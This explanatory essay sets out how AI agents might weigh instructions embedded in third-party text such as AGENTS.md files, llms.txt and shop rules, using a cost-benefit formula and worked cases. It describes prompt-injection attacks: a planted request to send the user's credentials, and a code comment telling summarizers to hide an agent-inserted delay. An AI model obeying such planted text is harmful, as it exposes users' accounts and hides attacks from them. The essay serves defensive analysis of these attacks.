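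The three views conflict less than they seem to, because the data-only and delegation views are mostly about what can give an agent a reason to act, while Amazon's is about what an agent may do with somebody else's property. An agent can consistently refuse to take new tasks from a stranger's text while sometimes letting that text limit how it carries out its existing task. It then needs a way to decide which limits and advice to accept.

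### Five questions

These questions cover most of what matters:

1. Does the writer control the thing the instruction concerns?
2. Does the instruction call for restraint or for action?
3. Does following it serve the user's task?
4. Could the user have known about it?
5. What would a wrong decision cost?

Outside parties have standing to instruct an agent only about what they control. The Linux maintainers control what enters the kernel, so they can decide who signs patches. But a website doesn't control the answer an agent gives its user, so it can't use its llms.txt file to forbid the agent to mention competitors. In an OpenAI example, a model should follow a similar rule from a store that tells its own assistant not to bring up other shops, but that store is the assistant's principal. Control isn't enough by itself, because a toolmaker controls its own tool and can still build one that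 steals data.

Requests for restraint are usually safer to follow than requests for action, because an agent can resume work once the user has decided but can't take back a sent email. Still, a request worded as restraint can do harm. In NVIDIA's attack on Codex, a code comment told AI summarizers not to mention a delay that the agent had added, and following it kept the user from learning about the attack. An agent should refuse any outsider's request to hide its own work from its user.

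If an action has no connection to what the user asked for, the agent has good reason to reject it. But a connection doesn't prove that whoever wrote the instruction is honest. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. An instruction to install a look-alike software package seems to serve the task as well as an honest one. An instruction to refrain from something needs less connection to the task. For example, the kernel's ban on AI sign-offs doesn't help the user finish sooner, but the agent should still respect it.

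The user's knowledge matters because people can't knowingly delegate authority to text they don't know exists. A developer who wants a change to their own project knows that it has an AGENTS.md, or could easily find out, while someone who asks about a blog post can't see a line that the site hides from the screen. But whether the user knows about an instruction is more useful for deciding what to tell them than for deciding what to do. Following the Evil Martians pointer is harmless even though few readers know about it, and a clause deep in a shop's terms isn't fair just because the user could have found it.

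The more harm a wrong decision could do, the more evidence the agent needs. OpenAI tells its models that when a user's goals are unclear, they should minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. This means weighting how bad a mistake would be by how likely it is.

### Weighing the benefit against the harm

A simple formula shows how this could work. Let p be the chance that an instruction is hostile, B the benefit of following it if it is honest, and H the harm of following it if it is hostile. The agent should follow the instruction if:

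```
(1 - p) × B > p × H
```

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a stranger's AGENTS.md has a command for running the tests and, further down, a request to send the user's login credentials to a shared test server. The agent estimates a 1 percent chance that the file is hostile. Following either instruction would save the user 20 minutes if it were honest. The agent runs commands in an isolated environment, so cleaning up after a hostile test command would take an hour. But the agent can also use the user's password manager, and if the credentials were stolen, the user would lose 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks.

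| | Test command | Sending credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is hostile (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Benefit if honest (B) | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Harm if hostile (H) | 60 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
| Expected benefit, (1 - p) × B | 19.8 minutes | 19.8 minutes |
| Expected harm, p × H | 0.6 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Decision | Follow | Do not follow |

Rearranging the formula gives the highest risk the agent should accept, which is B / (B + H). That is 25 percent for the test command and about 0.2 percent for the credentials. An agent can therefore trust a file enough to run its test command and still be right to refuse another instruction in the same file.

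Using the same p for both instructions understates the risk of following the request for credentials. Honest projects rarely make such a request, so its presence is evidence of an attack. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 files are hostile, and the request appears in half of the hostile files and one in a thousand honest ones. Then 500 hostile files and 99 honest files contain it, so about 83 percent of files with the request are hostile.

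Whether the agent should run the test command depends on the isolated environment. On the user's own computer, a hostile command could read the same credentials, which would raise the possible harm to 10,000 minutes. At a 1 percent risk, the agent should not run it there. In the user's own project, the risk might be only 0.1 percent, and running the command would be worthwhile again, with an expected benefit of 19.98 minutes against an expected harm of 10.

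The agent can also ask the user. If a question takes one minute and the user always answers correctly, asking gains 18.8 minutes on average for either instruction. For the isolated test command, that is slightly less than the 19.2 minutes expected from running it without asking. For the credentials, asking is better than sending them or refusing. TechRepublic recommends mandatory human approval for any use of credentials. But real users tire of questions, so an agent should save its questions for decisions that could do serious harm.

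A formula can't supply a reliable value for p, because an attacker who learns that agents readily run test commands will put the attack in a test command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* also proves, more generally, that if an agent has exactly the same evidence in two situations, it must be equally likely to act in both, whatever its policy, even if the request is genuine in one and an attack in the other. Making the agent more willing to act on the genuine request therefore also makes it more likely to carry out the attack. The agent can avoid this trade-off only if it has better evidence, such as proof of who sent the request.

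The formula also works poorly for requests that an agent hold back. A shop that turns agents away may be honest and still leave the user worse off, so the chance that the shop is hostile is the wrong thing to estimate. And an agent that considers only its user's time will overlook harm to anyone else.

### Six cases

The table applies the five questions to cases from earlier sections, on the assumption that the test command belongs to the user's own project and the user has given no special instructions.

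| Instruction | Does the writer control the subject? | Restraint or action? | Does it serve the task? | Could the user have known? | Cost of a wrong decision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test command (AGENTS.md) | Yes | Action | Yes | Yes | Usually small | Follow |
| Upload the user's data (a stranger's file) | No | Action | No | Unlikely | Large and permanent | Refuse and tell the user |
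| Use a Markdown copy (a web page) | Yes | Optional action | Slightly | Not if hidden | Very small | Use it if it helps |
| Do not mention competitors (llms.txt) | No | Restraint | No | Unlikely | A misleading answer | Ignore |
| Do not add AI sign-offs (a project's rules) | Yes | Restraint | Indirectly | Yes | Small, since the user can sign | Follow |
| Leave checkout to a human (a shop's rules) | Yes, for its own checkout | Restraint | Partly | Possibly | A delay, or an unwanted purchase | Stop before payment and tell the user |

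An agent can't judge all six instructions by asking a single question. The user may not know about either the Markdown copy or the data upload, but the upload involves something the writer doesn't control and could do lasting harm. The rules on competitors and sign-offs both ask the agent to refrain from something, but only the project is making a rule about its own affairs.

Some of the answers depend on what the user asked for. If the user had asked the agent to send a crash report to a project, uploading some data would be part of the task, and the agent should first show the user what the report contains. The sign-off rule would apply even if the user told the agent to sign, because the certification has to come from a human.

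The checkout rule is the hardest to decide. The shop controls its payment page, but the account and the money belong to the user. If the agent stops with a full basket, the user can finish the purchase in a few clicks, so the agent doesn't have to settle whose claim is stronger.

### When restraint harms the user

An agent can't safely honor every request for restraint, even though doing less rarely breaks anything, because a seller could then avoid price comparison just by forbidding it. In November 2025, Amazon blocked ChatGPT from its website in the same week that ChatGPT gained a tool for comparing prices and checking reviews, according to TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent*. If an agent leaves such a large shop out of a comparison without telling the user, the comparison may look complete and the user may pay more.

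A seller's motives for banning AI agents can be hard to judge. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon is more interested in "serving you ads, sponsored results" and upsells. Perplexity has a competing product to promote, but Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Digital Watch notes critics' fears that rules for agents could protect Amazon from competition. Constantin reports that Amazon has also complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, though Meta says Muse can't see users' passwords. An agent that reads only the words "no AI agents" can't tell which of these concerns led to the rule.

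An agent's restraint can also shield a company from criticism. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and others filed in support of Perplexity, describes how journalists and researchers use automated tools to study discrimination, misinformation and advertising online. It also mentions a lawsuit alleging that Amazon inflated list prices to make its Prime Day discounts look better. A reporter checking that claim might need price records for thousands of products, and a rule against automated visitors would block the reporter along with careless shopping bots.

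One reply is that the agent can stop, tell the user and let them decide what to do. In a price comparison, it could name the shop it left out and provide a link, so the user could check that price in a minute. This would respect the shop's request without hiding the gap from the user, and the agent would not have to guess at anyone's motives. It works well when the remaining step is small and the user can take it.

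The reply fails when the user can't realistically do the rest by hand. The ACLU brief points out that a person could do each step of most automated research, but the whole job would take far too long without software. A reporter who is told to open the other 50,000 pages personally has no real choice. Someone who relies on an agent because a disability makes a website hard to use may be in the same position. Agents also work when nobody is there to answer, and a cheap train fare may be gone by the time the user reads the message.

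Asking the user also doesn't help with a rule like the llms.txt ban on mentioning competitors. Asking about every such line would waste the user's time on something the website's owner had no right to demand. The agent should give a complete answer without asking.

Finally, the user may hear about the refusal and tell the agent to continue. Whether the agent should do so still depends partly on who controls what. A site owner has a stronger claim over purchases and logged-in accounts than over public pages. If neither the law nor the developer's rules prevent it, the agent could reasonably keep collecting public prices for the reporter, slowly enough not to burden the site. Before using an account whose terms forbid agents, it should warn the user of the risk.
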